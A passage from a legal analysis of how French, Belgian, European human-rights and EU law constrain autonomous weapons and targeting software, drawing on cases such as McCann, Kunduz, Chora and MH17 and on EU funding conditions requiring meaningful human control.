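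But it does not cover the weapons the committee calls partially autonomous, because they still carry out a commander's order. The 2014 decision is also a weak basis for a ban. The Constitutional Council used the principle to justify restrictions on soldiers' political activities, not on the government's choice of weapons. A government could even cite its freedom to dispose of the armed forces as a reason courts should not restrict that choice.

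No French court has ruled on the matter, and there are few ways to bring it before one. In 2000 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, refused to review the decision to send French forces into the Kosovo war because it considered that decision inseparable from the conduct of foreign relations. A challenge to automated strikes in a foreign campaign would probably meet the same objection.

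Political responsibility in France therefore depends largely on parliament, which has less power over deployments than the Bundestag. Under Article 35 of the constitution, the government must inform parliament within three days of the start of a foreign intervention, but needs its approval only if the intervention lasts more than four months. The intervention in Mali began on 11 January 2013, and parliament voted on 22 April. A government could start and finish a two-week campaign of automated strikes without a parliamentary vote.

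### Belgium's resolution and Poland's airliner case

In July 2018 the Belgian Chamber of Representatives adopted a resolution calling on the government to support an international ban on "killer robots" and to ensure that Belgian forces never use them in military operations. It also asked the government to help develop an international definition of these weapons. Because no definition yet existed, the government could comply with a narrow one and still buy drones that select their own targets.

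A resolution of this kind has political weight but does not legally bind the Belgian government, and a soldier who used such a weapon would not break the law merely by ignoring the resolution. Belgium has passed binding statutes against other weapons, banning anti-personnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, both before an international treaty did so. A similar statute on autonomous weapons would need a definition precise enough for a court to apply, and it would bind later governments until parliament repealed it.

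In 2008 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked civilian aircraft. Like the German court two years earlier, it relied on the right to life and on human dignity, which the Polish constitution also protects as inviolable. The two judgments make it more plausible that European constitutions forbid a state to kill innocent people deliberately in peacetime. Neither settles whether software may choose among enemy soldiers in a war.

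## The right to life and responsibility for an unlawful strike

Relatives of people killed in a drone strike can seldom get a constitutional court to hear them, but they may be able to complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. It hears cases from individuals and governments against any state bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life. Apart from the death penalty, which later protocols abolished for the states that joined them, it allows a state to kill only with force that is "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes. The purposes, which do not include defeating an enemy army, are defending somebody from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape, and quelling a riot or insurrection.

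### Necessity, planning and honest belief

In March 1988 British special forces shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. The soldiers had been told that the three had parked a car bomb there and could set it off by remote control. But the three were unarmed, carried no detonator and had not yet brought the bomb to Gibraltar. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the Strasbourg court cleared the soldiers' own actions because they had honestly believed, for good reasons at the time, that they had to shoot to save lives. It found by ten votes to nine, however, that the United Kingdom had violated Article 2. The authorities had let the suspects cross the border, made too little allowance for mistakes in their intelligence and presented guesses to the soldiers as facts.

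The European Court of Human Rights still uses both parts of this reasoning. In *Armani Da Silva v United Kingdom* (2016), about a Brazilian electrician whom London police mistook for a suicide bomber, the court explained that it assesses an officer's belief from the officer's own standpoint and considers whether the belief was reasonable mainly to determine whether it was genuine. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), it repeated that it must examine how the authorities planned and controlled an operation, as well as the actions of the people who fired.

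Suppose camera software at a railway station marks a man holding a tripod as carrying a rifle, and a police officer relies on it and shoots him. The officer is in much the same position as the soldiers in Gibraltar and may have had good reasons to trust the software. The harder questions are for the people who bought it, tested it and decided what officers would see. If the software estimated only a 70% chance that he was armed and the screen just showed the word "armed", they repeated the Gibraltar planners' mistake of presenting a suspicion as a certainty.

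If the system fires by itself, nobody holds any belief about the particular person it targets. The official who switched it on may honestly believe that people who match the profile are usually dangerous, but Article 2 requires force to be absolutely necessary against a particular person at a particular moment. A court that accepted the official's general belief as sufficient would be accepting in advance that a predictable share of the killings would be mistaken.

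### Why police can hardly use autonomous weapons

Police may use lethal force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, only if milder means would fail, and only as far as the threat requires. Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024) explain in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence* that software would therefore have to work out within seconds whether a person intends to kill. They doubt that machines can do this reliably, and think this doubt is reason enough for states not to use fully autonomous weapons for now.

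Even with better software, lethal force by an armed robot would be harder to justify as absolutely necessary than lethal force by an officer. Officers often shoot because they fear for their own lives, whereas a robot has no life to defend and can usually wait longer before firing.

From the early 1970s, East Germany used automatic weapons against civilians at its border, mounting devices on the fence that fired metal fragments when somebody touched a wire. After reunification, German courts convicted senior East German officials over deaths at the border. Three of them argued before the European Court of Human Rights that East German law had allowed their actions, but they lost in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v Germany* (2001). Gomes Beirão and Wouters note that the judges relied partly on the "automatic and indiscriminate effect" of mines and automatic-fire systems. A modern gun with a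 camera would be just as automatic, though it might be less indiscriminate.

Article 2 is less restrictive of other police machines. Police in Texas killed a gunman with a remote-controlled robot in 2016, and a European court would probably assess such a killing as it would a rifle shot, because a person made the decision. A system that automatically brings down drones near an airport would be even easier to justify, because it does not aim at people. The police would still have to plan for falling debris.

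### When the Convention applies in war

In wartime a state may derogate from parts of the Convention, which means suspending them as far as the situation strictly requires. Article 15(2) permits this for the right to life only for "deaths resulting from lawful acts of war". No government appears to have used that exception. Without such a derogation, the text of Article 2 would seem to forbid shooting a sleeping enemy soldier, which humanitarian law allows.

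*Hassan v United Kingdom* (2014) offers a possible solution. British troops captured a young Iraqi in 2003 and held him in a camp. The Convention's list of permitted grounds for detention does not include holding prisoners of war, and Britain had not derogated from the Convention. The court nevertheless accepted the detention because it interpreted the list in light of the Geneva Conventions.

If the court treated killing as it treated detention in *Hassan*, a strike that complied with humanitarian law would also comply with Article 2, but it has not yet done so. In the 2025 case it examined only attacks that breached humanitarian law, and expressly left open how to treat lawful killings by a state that has not derogated. It rejected the idea that humanitarian law can displace the Convention altogether, and used humanitarian law as a guide to what the Convention requires. The court will probably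 follow *Hassan* eventually, since otherwise almost any army that defended its country would violate Article 2, but a government that wanted certainty could derogate.

The Convention also protects only people within a state's jurisdiction, which normally means its own territory. In *Banković v Belgium* (2001), the court declined to examine a NATO airstrike on Belgrade because the victims were outside the jurisdiction of the states that had carried it out. In *Georgia v Russia (II)* (2021), it held that Russia's military operations during the five days of fighting in August 2008 fell outside Russia's jurisdiction. The judges thought that armies' struggle for control "in a context of chaos" ruled out control over individuals as well as territory. After these rulings, the Convention seemed not to protect people targeted by drones abroad.

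The 2025 judgment restored some of the jurisdiction that the Georgian ruling had excluded. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had planned its attacks across Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 to take and keep territory, and that they did not result from chaos. Russia had therefore exercised authority and control over the people its attacks affected. The legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2025) calls the judgment a "watershed moment" and notes wide criticism of the Georgian ruling.

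However, the judges distinguished *Banković* rather than overruling it, so a European state that bombs an armed group abroad without wanting territory could still rely on it. People facing the same bombing would then be protected or not depending on the attacker's war aims. The court has also recognised jurisdiction in cases of "proximate targeting", such as the poisoning of the Russian dissident Alexander Litvinenko in London. A drone crew that follows one person for an hour arguably comes close to this, but a commander who sends a drone to find any howitzer does not. A state might therefore owe less protection to people it knows less about.

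These limits matter less for a state that fights on its own territory. A Lithuanian drone over Lithuania, for example, operates within the country's ordinary jurisdiction. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022, so the court cannot rule on the reported killing of civilians by a Russian autonomous drone in July 2026.

### The radar that identified MH17 as a "foe"

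In the same 2025 judgment, the court probably came as close as it ever has to ruling on targeting software. On 17 July 2014 a Russian-supplied Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. A full Buk system has eleven vehicles, including a command post and a separate radar for finding targets. The crew that shot down the airliner had only one of these vehicles, a launcher with its own radar.

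According to Dutch evidence that Russia did not contest, this radar could positively identify only its own side's military aircraft and labelled everything else, including airliners, "foe". The judges accepted that the crew most likely thought they were firing at a military aircraft.

The court still found a breach of humanitarian law. Anyone who used the launcher on its own needed some other means of telling airliners from military aircraft, and Russia produced no evidence that the crew had one. Russia had also failed to protect passengers from an obvious risk. It could have closed its airspace near the border, involved air traffic controllers or warned Ukraine and the airlines. The court called such measures "the very minimum steps" for a state that deploys a weapon like this.

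The same reasoning could apply to a drone whose software recognises friendly vehicles and treats every other tracked vehicle as hostile. The developers would have built the mistake into the categories before any operator saw a target. Ukraine's Avengers puts an orange frame around equipment it can't classify, which avoids this defect as long as nobody fires at that equipment.

The judgment leaves open a possible defence for a state that has tested its software carefully. The Human Rights Law Centre, which intervened in the case, argued that an honest and reasonable mistake should violate neither humanitarian law nor Article 2 if those in charge took every feasible precaution. The judges did not decide this point because there was no evidence that Russia had taken any precautions.

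### The Council of Europe's resolution and AI treaty

The Council of Europe, which drew up the Convention, has dealt with autonomous weapons directly only in a non-binding text, Resolution 2485. Its Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, adopted the resolution in January 2023. The Assembly interprets Article 2 as requiring each state to define by law the limited circumstances in which it may use these weapons. It also calls for human control at every stage of a weapon's life and supports the two-tier approach.

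In its summary, *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report by the Swiss politician Cottier (2023), describes weapons that select and kill targets without any meaningful human control as already illegal, because they could never comply with humanitarian law or human rights law. No Strasbourg judgment establishes this for armed conflict. The report left police use of such weapons for separate study because it did not seem to be occurring in member states at the time.

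The draft Cottier presented invited governments to consider starting work within the Council of Europe if the Geneva talks produced no agreement in a reasonable time. Governments that prefer to wait can now cite the mandate for 2027 and 2028. The Council's statute also excludes "matters relating to national defence" from its scope, although the Convention applies in war.

The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on artificial intelligence similarly excludes defence, and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. Gomes Beirão and Wouters call the defence exclusion a missed opportunity. The treaty can cover police weapons, but it neither bans autonomous ones nor expressly requires human control over them. Each state assesses the risk itself, so Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights remains the stronger limit.

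### Kunduz and the duty to investigate

After a suspicious death, Article 2 requires an effective investigation. It must be prompt, independent, capable of establishing whether the force was lawful, and open enough for the family to protect its interests. The main case on airstrikes abroad is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), which concerns a strike in Afghanistan. On 3 September 2009, insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz and got them stuck on a sandbank. Villagers came to collect the fuel.

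A German colonel watched the scene on a video feed from an aircraft. To obtain air support, he declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although they were not. An informant repeatedly reported to the base that only insurgents were present. The American pilots suggested flying low to scatter the crowd, but the colonel refused. The pilots dropped two bombs at 1.49 a.m. Abdul Hanan's two sons, aged twelve and eight, were among the dead. Nobody has established the total number of deaths. Germany later paid 5,000 dollars each for 91 dead and 11 injured people, without accepting liability.

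Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010. The relevant war crime required direct intent to cause excessive civilian harm, and the colonel had believed there were no civilians at the river. The prosecutor found this credible because the informant had been reliable a few days earlier and the video matched his description. But the insurgents dressed like everyone else, so the video could confirm where the tankers and the crowd were, but not who was a civilian. A commander could make the same mistake with a high software score and a drone video that shows only the same outline.

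Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the investigation, not the strike itself. The court unanimously found no violation, according to the press release in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). But it held that Germany had a duty to investigate the strike, even though it took place in Afghanistan during active hostilities. The duty arose because Germany had kept exclusive power to prosecute its soldiers for serious crimes, Afghan authorities could not legally investigate them, and both humanitarian law and German law required an investigation. The Berlin human rights organisation ECCHR stressed the importance of this finding in *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021). European armies often keep similar powers over their troops abroad, so the duty to investigate may apply even where the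 court would not examine the strike itself.

### Compensation after Kunduz and Chora

German courts rejected the relatives' claims for damages. In October 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that the ordinary law on liability for officials does not cover the Bundeswehr's armed operations abroad, and that the colonel had in any case not breached his duties. In 2020 the Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint against this ruling. It expressed doubts about excluding liability altogether but did not need to decide the question, because the lower courts had found no breach of duty. After an automated strike, claimants would therefore have to overcome the exclusion and prove a breach, and probably only the ministry would hold the evidence they need.

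A Dutch court took a different approach to evidence. In June 2007 Dutch forces were defending the Chora valley in Afghanistan against a large Taliban attack. In the early hours of 17 June, aircraft bombed a walled residential complex that the army had numbered 4131. Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims* reports 18 deaths, while the claimants' lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira count at least 15.

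The District Court of The Hague asked whether a reasonable commander could have treated the complex as a military target on the information available at the time. Little of that information remained, according to the English extracts that Bamnios compiled in *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)*. The army had located enemy units near the complex about 20 hours before the bombing, and its troops had come under fire from roughly that direction about 15 hours before. The state conceded that this was not enough, but argued that more recent intelligence must have existed and that staff had not recorded everything.

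In November 2022 the court ruled for the claimants, holding that a state that deliberately bombs a home must be able to explain why it considered the home a military target. The judges based their decision on the state's failure to give that explanation. They said they had not found a war crime, or even established that the complex was civilian. The government announced on 3 February 2023 that it would not appeal and would pay compensation.

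An air controller had "positively identified" the complex before the bombs fell, but this meant only that the pilot was looking at the building the army had chosen earlier, not that fighters were still there. In automated targeting, software that guides a drone precisely to an old entry in a shared database provides the same limited confirmation.

Some Dutch soldiers objected that judges do not understand decisions made under such pressure. Just Security also reports that the legal scholar Marten Zwanenburg criticized the ruling for putting a heavy burden on armies to record and keep information during combat. That concern is fair for a platoon under fire, but much less so for software, which can log its own operation automatically.

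### What an automated strike has to record

No treaty specifies which records a state must keep of an automated strike, though campaigners have proposed mandatory logs. The judgments give governments a strong practical reason to keep such records. In the case against Russia, the European Court of Human Rights held that when there were credible reports of unlawful attacks, the state had to show that it had complied with humanitarian law. The judges said Russia could have provided evidence such as information on its targeting decisions, choice of weapons and precautions. Secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding this evidence, because the court introduced a special procedure for highly sensitive documents in 2023.

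For a drone that searches for howitzers, investigators would need at least the following:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Software version, settings and test results | Whether the army knew how often the software errs in such conditions |
| Images and scores for the target, with times | Whether the information was recent and concerned this vehicle |
| What the operator saw, for how long, and what they did | Whether a person checked the target or merely confirmed it |
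| The order, with its limits on area, time and targets | What the commander authorised and expected |
| Warnings and contact after launch | Whether anybody could have stopped the attack |

Unlike a human witness, software can be run again on the same images. If the army keeps those images and the exact version of the program, engineers can check whether it still marks the tractor as a howitzer, then change the light or the angle to find out what caused the mistake. They also need the operator's records, because these tests do not show what the operator understood.

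The worst gaps in the evidence will occur when a drone loses its radio link, because the explosion usually destroys the data stored on board. The least evidence would therefore remain from the strikes that humans supervised least. An army could save everything up to the loss of contact and film the site afterwards with another drone. It would also have to keep the files for years. The Chora judgment came 15 years after the bombing, and according to Just Security, the Dutch court expected records to be kept for as long as victims can sue, which is five years in the Netherlands.

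### The responsibility gap

Many critics doubt that anybody could be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes, however good the records. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He assumes that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not foresee this choice and may have warned of the risk. The commander could not control it. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths, so using such weapons is unethical.

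The argument is most persuasive for a machine that makes choices nobody could have anticipated. It is less persuasive for a drone that sometimes mistakes tractors for howitzers, because engineers can measure the error rate and the commander can ask them for it. If nobody can foresee what a weapon will do, that is also a reason to blame the person who launched it, since humanitarian law forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Cottier similarly treats an autonomous weapon as the tool of the person who commits a war crime with it.

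Criminal law still leaves a gap, mainly because of its rules on intent. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person must normally mean to cause a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who expects a drone to hit a howitzer does not intend to kill a farmer, and carelessness is not enough. But in the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That standard might cover a commander who knew that the software was unreliable around tractors and sent the drone over farmland anyway.

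National law can impose wider liability. The German prosecutor in the Kunduz case considered that ordinary criminal law also applied, but that the colonel was not liable for murder because the strike was lawful under international law. If a commander launched a drone without taking feasible precautions, that defence might fail, and a prosecutor could consider a charge of negligent killing.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be liable for crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone can't commit one. It would apply if an operator knowingly approved civilian targets and the commander ignored the evidence. When no operator is involved, prosecutors would have to charge the commander directly for launching the weapon. The East German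 convictions show that prosecutors can also pursue senior officials for deaths that result from a system those officials maintained.

The usual reply to Sparrow is that states remain responsible even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do. In the MH17 case, the European Court of Human Rights did not need to determine who had fired the missile, because Russia was responsible for both its own crew and the separatists. The Dutch court ordered compensation for Chora without finding anyone guilty of a crime.

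This closes the gap in attributing a strike, but only if the strike was unlawful. If an army tested its software properly, the commander took every feasible precaution and the drone hit a farmer's tractor anyway, perhaps nobody broke the law and the farmer's family has no claim. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even without fault. Germany's payments after Kunduz show that a government can pay without admitting guilt.

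Compensation would not satisfy Sparrow, because it holds no person responsible. But artillery shells also fall short through nobody's fault, and few people think this makes artillery illegitimate. The greater danger with targeting software is that an army divides the work among so many people that each can blame another for a foreseeable mistake. The army can reduce that danger by naming, before the first strike, one officer responsible for the software's settings and another responsible for each mission. Either officer could then be punished under military law for neglecting those duties, even if a prosecutor could not prove a war crime.

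## What EU law regulates and what it leaves to states

The European Court of Human Rights normally examines a strike only after people have died. The EU could in principle act earlier by regulating the companies that build weapons and targeting software, but its members have given it little power over defence. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Decisions on foreign and defence policy normally need the agreement of all 27 governments, and the exceptions do not cover decisions with military implications. The treaty also rules out legislation in this field, and the EU's Court of Justice has very little power to review decisions made in it.

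A single government could block an EU ban on autonomous weapons. Even if all 27 governments agreed on a ban as a matter of defence policy, the Court of Justice could not normally enforce it.

Some EU law applies to soldiers. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled in a Slovenian soldier's case that the EU's limits on working time can apply to routine guard duty, but not to military operations. The limits therefore do not cover an officer who approves targets in a war, since that officer is taking part in an operation.

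The EU has much stronger powers over industry, research and trade, where a qualified majority of governments can usually legislate together with the European Parliament. It uses these powers to help pay for weapons development, and it can attach conditions to the money. Its binding rules on autonomous weapons are therefore in subsidy programmes, and a government that pays for a weapon itself does not have to follow those rules.

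### Where the AI Act's military exclusion ends

The AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Article 2(3) excludes the sale and use of AI systems "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. Recital 24, part of the Act's preamble, bases this exclusion partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union and describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

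The word "exclusively" affects software with more than one kind of customer. If a company supplies a program that finds people and vehicles in drone video only to the Bundeswehr for military use, the Act does not apply. If the company also markets the program to the police, it has to comply with the Act, but the Bundeswehr's own use remains excluded. An army can also use an ordinary commercial program for targeting without coming under the Act.

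A system's purpose can change after it is sold. If the army lends its system to the police to look for smugglers, even briefly, the Act applies, and recital 24 makes the police responsible for compliance. Compliance would be difficult because the Act requires test results and technical documents that a manufacturer normally prepares during development, and those for a military system may be secret.

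A government might try to avoid the problem by calling the police operation a matter of national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telephone and internet data, the Court of Justice distinguished threats to national security from crime, even serious crime. Terrorism can count as a threat to national security, but smuggling usually does not.

Civilian systems that do similar work face much stricter rules. Cameras at a railway station, for example, can compare travellers' faces with a list of wanted people. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists real-time police use of this technology in public places among nine prohibited practices, although the Act allows narrow exceptions, such as to prevent a terrorist attack. Other remote biometric identification counts as high-risk.

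Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this verification rule for police, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus postponed them to December 2027.

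The AI Act does not bind an army in war. If the German army used a system like Lavender to select a man as a target because his face matched a photograph, the Act would not require anyone to check the match. Police who wanted to arrest the same man might need two people to confirm it. Humanitarian law requires the army to verify its target, but it does not specify how many people must do so.

Armies could adopt the two-person check voluntarily. At five minutes per target, a second check of Delta's roughly 2,000 targets a day would raise the number of officers needed from 21 to 42. It need not delay a strike if both officers check the target at the same time. However, armies would need to adapt the rule, because it covers only the identification of people by their bodies. It does not cover software that identifies objects, such as rifles or howitzers, even when the police use it.

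### The Defence Fund's condition

*Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) established the European Defence Fund, which pays groups of companies and research institutes to develop military technology together and has about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. Article 10(6) bars funding for products that international law prohibits. It also bars the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that carry out "strikes against humans" if there is no "possibility for meaningful human control" over their "selection and engagement" decisions. The regulation defines neither autonomous weapons nor meaningful human control.

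In *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36, Turek (2024) calls the fund's regulation the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The Commission had proposed only a recital about weapons designed to strike "without any human control over the engagement decisions". The European Parliament moved the subject into the binding articles. Its first version required meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets", which is stricter than the final law.

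The word "possibility" was not in Parliament's first version. Read literally, it makes a weapon eligible for funding if somebody can control it, even if nobody does. A drone might have one setting in which the operator approves each attack on a soldier and another in which it attacks without approval. The first setting would make the drone eligible, even though the second would make it an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25 of the Geneva report. The EU could therefore fund a weapon that its own members want to regulate in Geneva.

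The European Parliament's *Parliamentary question* (2020), an official answer to a member of parliament, described the excluded weapons as those that "do not envisage" meaningful human control. This suggests a slightly stricter test, under which designers must plan for human control rather than merely allow it. But the answer concerned a draft of the regulation and is not binding.

The phrase "selection and engagement" means that a human must be able to control the choice of target as well as the decision to fire. A button that stops the drone is not enough if the software alone chooses which soldier to attack. France could still argue that a commander controls selection by fixing the area, the time and the type of target, particularly because the final text no longer mentions individual targets. The condition does not cover earlier steps in the kill chain. Software that finds and ranks targets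 for an officer is not an autonomous weapon, so Article 10(6) does not exclude it.

Because the condition concerns only "strikes against humans", the fund could pay for a drone that searches a forest for howitzers even if nobody could control which one it hit. If hitting a howitzer counted as a strike against humans because it would probably kill the crew, the phrase would exclude few strikes, since most military equipment has people in it or beside it. The EU thus distinguishes people from objects, as the ICRC does, but the ICRC would forbid autonomous weapons that target people, while the fund may support them if meaningful human control is possible.

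The exception for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes" matters for air defence systems that can shoot down crewed aircraft as well as missiles. A gun that only shoots down missiles does not strike humans, so it would not seem to need the exception. The meaning of "defensive" is less clear. If it describes the state's reason for fighting, the exception could cover almost any weapon that a country under attack might use, including an automatic gun on its border. A narrower reading, limited to systems that respond to a particular weapon or attack, is more convincing because that is what "countermeasure" normally means.

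It is also somewhat unclear whether Article 10(6) covers research. The article refers only to "development", and the regulation distinguishes development actions, which lead to new or improved products, from research actions, which acquire new knowledge. A company could therefore argue that it may study how software might select soldiers as targets without human control. However, the article is in the part of the regulation that applies to both kinds of project, so the Commission has good grounds for refusing research meant to lead to such a weapon.

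Turek points out that all 27 governments voted for the regulation, including some that had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks. This weakens any claim that the term is unusable in law. The vote is weaker evidence that governments accept a ban, because they were voting on a large industrial fund that happened to contain the condition. Turek also infers from the separate sentence on autonomous weapons that lawmakers considered existing international law insufficient, but they may only have decided not to subsidise some lawful weapons.

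### Screening and what happens afterwards

The Commission checks each project before it signs a funding agreement. Applicants first assess the ethics of their own proposal. According to Turek, the Commission asks applicants in its guidelines which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the software supports human decisions, applicants must also explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the decision. The screening covers decision-support systems, which Article 10(6) does not mention.

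Commission staff and independent experts then check the proposals for serious ethical issues and look more closely at any that raise them. The Commission must reject a proposal that is ethically unacceptable, and it can write conditions into the funding agreement. For example, it could require the developers of the drone with two settings to leave out the automatic one.

This procedure's weakness is that it starts with information from applicants for the money. Experts can question what a company tells them about its software, but a paper assessment doesn't measure how often an operator notices a mistake. Turek recommended inviting the officials responsible for the fund to international talks to explain how they apply the test of meaningful human control. Their answers would be useful because they have had to apply a phrase that diplomats still argue about.

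The human control condition in Article 10(6) has little effect once the project ends. The fund's definition of development excludes "the production or use of weapons", and the EU does not own the products. Suppose companies from three countries develop a drone that requires an operator to approve each person it selects, and a defence ministry then buys it and pays another company to remove the approval step. Article 10(6) does not forbid this or require anyone to repay the grant. The regulation does require repayment if a company transfers ownership of the results to a non-associated country against the EU's security interests, so lawmakers could have attached a similar penalty to removing human control.

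In December 2025, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* opened the fund to Ukraine. Ukrainian companies that join a project must now meet the same condition, but their government can still buy other weapons with its own money.

### From ammunition to the SAFE loans

The European Union repeated the condition in its 2023 programme for ammunition and missile factories, and again in a programme for joint purchases that began later that year. Both versions omitted the exception for defensive systems. The second also extended the condition beyond development to weapons that governments were buying. Both programmes have ended.

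The wording changed in the European Union's *EDIP Regulation* (2025), which established a programme to strengthen the defence industry. EDIP does not fund lethal autonomous systems if they "operate outside a responsible chain of human command and control" or if nobody can use them in compliance with humanitarian law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025), which governs the SAFE loans that governments can use to buy weapons, contains no condition on autonomous weapons, only a recital preserving existing bans in international law.

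| Programme | Money and period | Purpose | Condition on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Fund | €9.5 billion, 2021–2027 | Research and development | Meaningful human control must be possible in strikes against humans, with an exception for defensive systems |
| Ammunition programme (ASAP) | €500 million, July 2023–June 2025 | Production of ammunition and missiles | The same, without the exception |
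| Joint purchases (EDIRPA) | €300 million, October 2023–December 2025 | Purchases by at least three member states | The same, without the exception |
| Defence industry programme (EDIP) | €1.5 billion, 2025–2027 | Production and joint purchases | A responsible chain of human command, and use that can comply with humanitarian law |
| SAFE loans | Up to €150 billion, with payments until the end of 2030 | Mainly joint purchases, including drones and AI | None |

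EDIP's condition covers more weapons than the Defence Fund's because it is not limited to strikes against humans, so it also applies to a drone that attacks only tanks. But its requirement of a responsible chain of command is weaker, because a soldier who launches a drone under orders is already part of one, even if the drone then chooses its own targets. The test of lawful use adds little because almost any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere, and the same problem weakens the first tier in Geneva. EDIP also excludes cluster munitions from funding, although not every EU member has joined the treaty against them. The EU can evidently exclude a weapon by name without waiting for a ban that binds all its members.

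The missing condition in SAFE matters more because its loans could total about sixteen times the Defence Fund's budget. They pay for finished weapons, so a government could use one to buy a drone whose development the Defence Fund would have refused to fund. SAFE does attach detailed conditions to the supply chain, including that parts from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries may make up no more than 35% of the cost of all components. That limit does not measure who influences the choice of targets, because imported software may cost little and still select them. The Lieber Institute notes that even Europe's flagship projects rely heavily on American cloud systems and software for combining sensor data, and questions whether European states can enforce their own standards of human control in them.

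In June 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify several laws that affect the defence industry. The explanatory memorandum in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists changes to the Defence Fund but mentions neither the ethics screening nor the condition on autonomous weapons. One change would let the fund pay for tests outside the EU, for example in Ukraine, where developers could learn how their software performs under real jamming. But a test on an enemy position would also be an attack, and the fund is not supposed to pay for the use of weapons, so the funding agreement would have to separate testing from use.

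Negotiators for Parliament and the governments had reached a provisional deal by mid-June 2026. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and Parliament strike deal to boost EU defence industry and readiness*, it reduces the administrative requirements for applicants. Shorter forms need not weaken the screening if the Commission keeps the questions on autonomous functions and human control.

### Exports

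National governments decide on arms exports, even when EU money helped to develop the weapon. They must apply the eight criteria in the EU's Common Position 2008/944. Under one criterion, they must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the equipment to commit serious violations of humanitarian law. None of the eight deals specifically with autonomous weapons or human control.

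The criterion on humanitarian law concerns the buyer's conduct more than the weapon. This works for an army that bombs hospitals, but less well for a careful army that buys a drone trained on images from Ukraine and uses it in a desert, where nobody has tested it. Licensing officials could still ask for error rates in the buyer's terrain and check whether the buyer can review the weapon and train its operators. They could also refuse to license the automatic setting.

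The Common Position on arms exports binds governments, but the Court of Justice cannot normally enforce it because it is part of EU foreign policy. Claimants have to use national courts, and a man from Gaza who challenged German export licences there failed. If one government has refused a sale, another must consult it before approving an essentially identical sale within three years of the refusal, but may still approve it.

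Software specially designed for a weapon falls under the rules on military exports, while general recognition software, which also has civilian uses, may fall under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods. That regulation applies directly in every member state because trade is an EU power. National authorities issue the licences under both sets of rules. Both also cover electronic transfers, so a company that sends a foreign army a retrained version of controlled software may need to check whether its licence covers the new version.

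The 2026 deal makes transfers between EU countries easier by adding two general licences that every member state must offer, one for certified suppliers and recipients and one for industrial partnerships within the EU. The Good Lobby's *The EU Defence Omnibus is now law* (2026) warns that the package could weaken democratic oversight of arms transfers. The concern is reasonable for a drone built in several countries, because its parts could move under a general licence to the country with the most permissive export policy. That country would still have to apply the eight criteria to the final sale.

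### Parliament's resolutions and the next budget

The European Parliament has asked for much more than the funding conditions provide. In a September 2018 resolution, it repeated its call for an international ban on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons that strike without meaningful human control. It recalled this position in a January 2021 resolution on AI and international law. In February 2022 it called for negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. These resolutions do not bind the Commission or any government.

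Parliament has more influence when it votes on a budget programme. It could insist on the Defence Fund's condition because governments needed its agreement to create the fund. Governments adopted SAFE under a treaty article on economic emergencies that gives Parliament no vote, which may explain why SAFE lacks the condition. Parliament has challenged the use of that article before the Court of Justice.

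This kind of condition expires when its programme ends. The Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for 2028 to 2034, which would take over the Defence Fund's work and include about €131 billion for defence, security and space. Lawmakers will have to decide whether its rules should require meaningful human control, use EDIP's weaker wording or follow SAFE. They could also extend the condition to purchases and to software that proposes people as targets.

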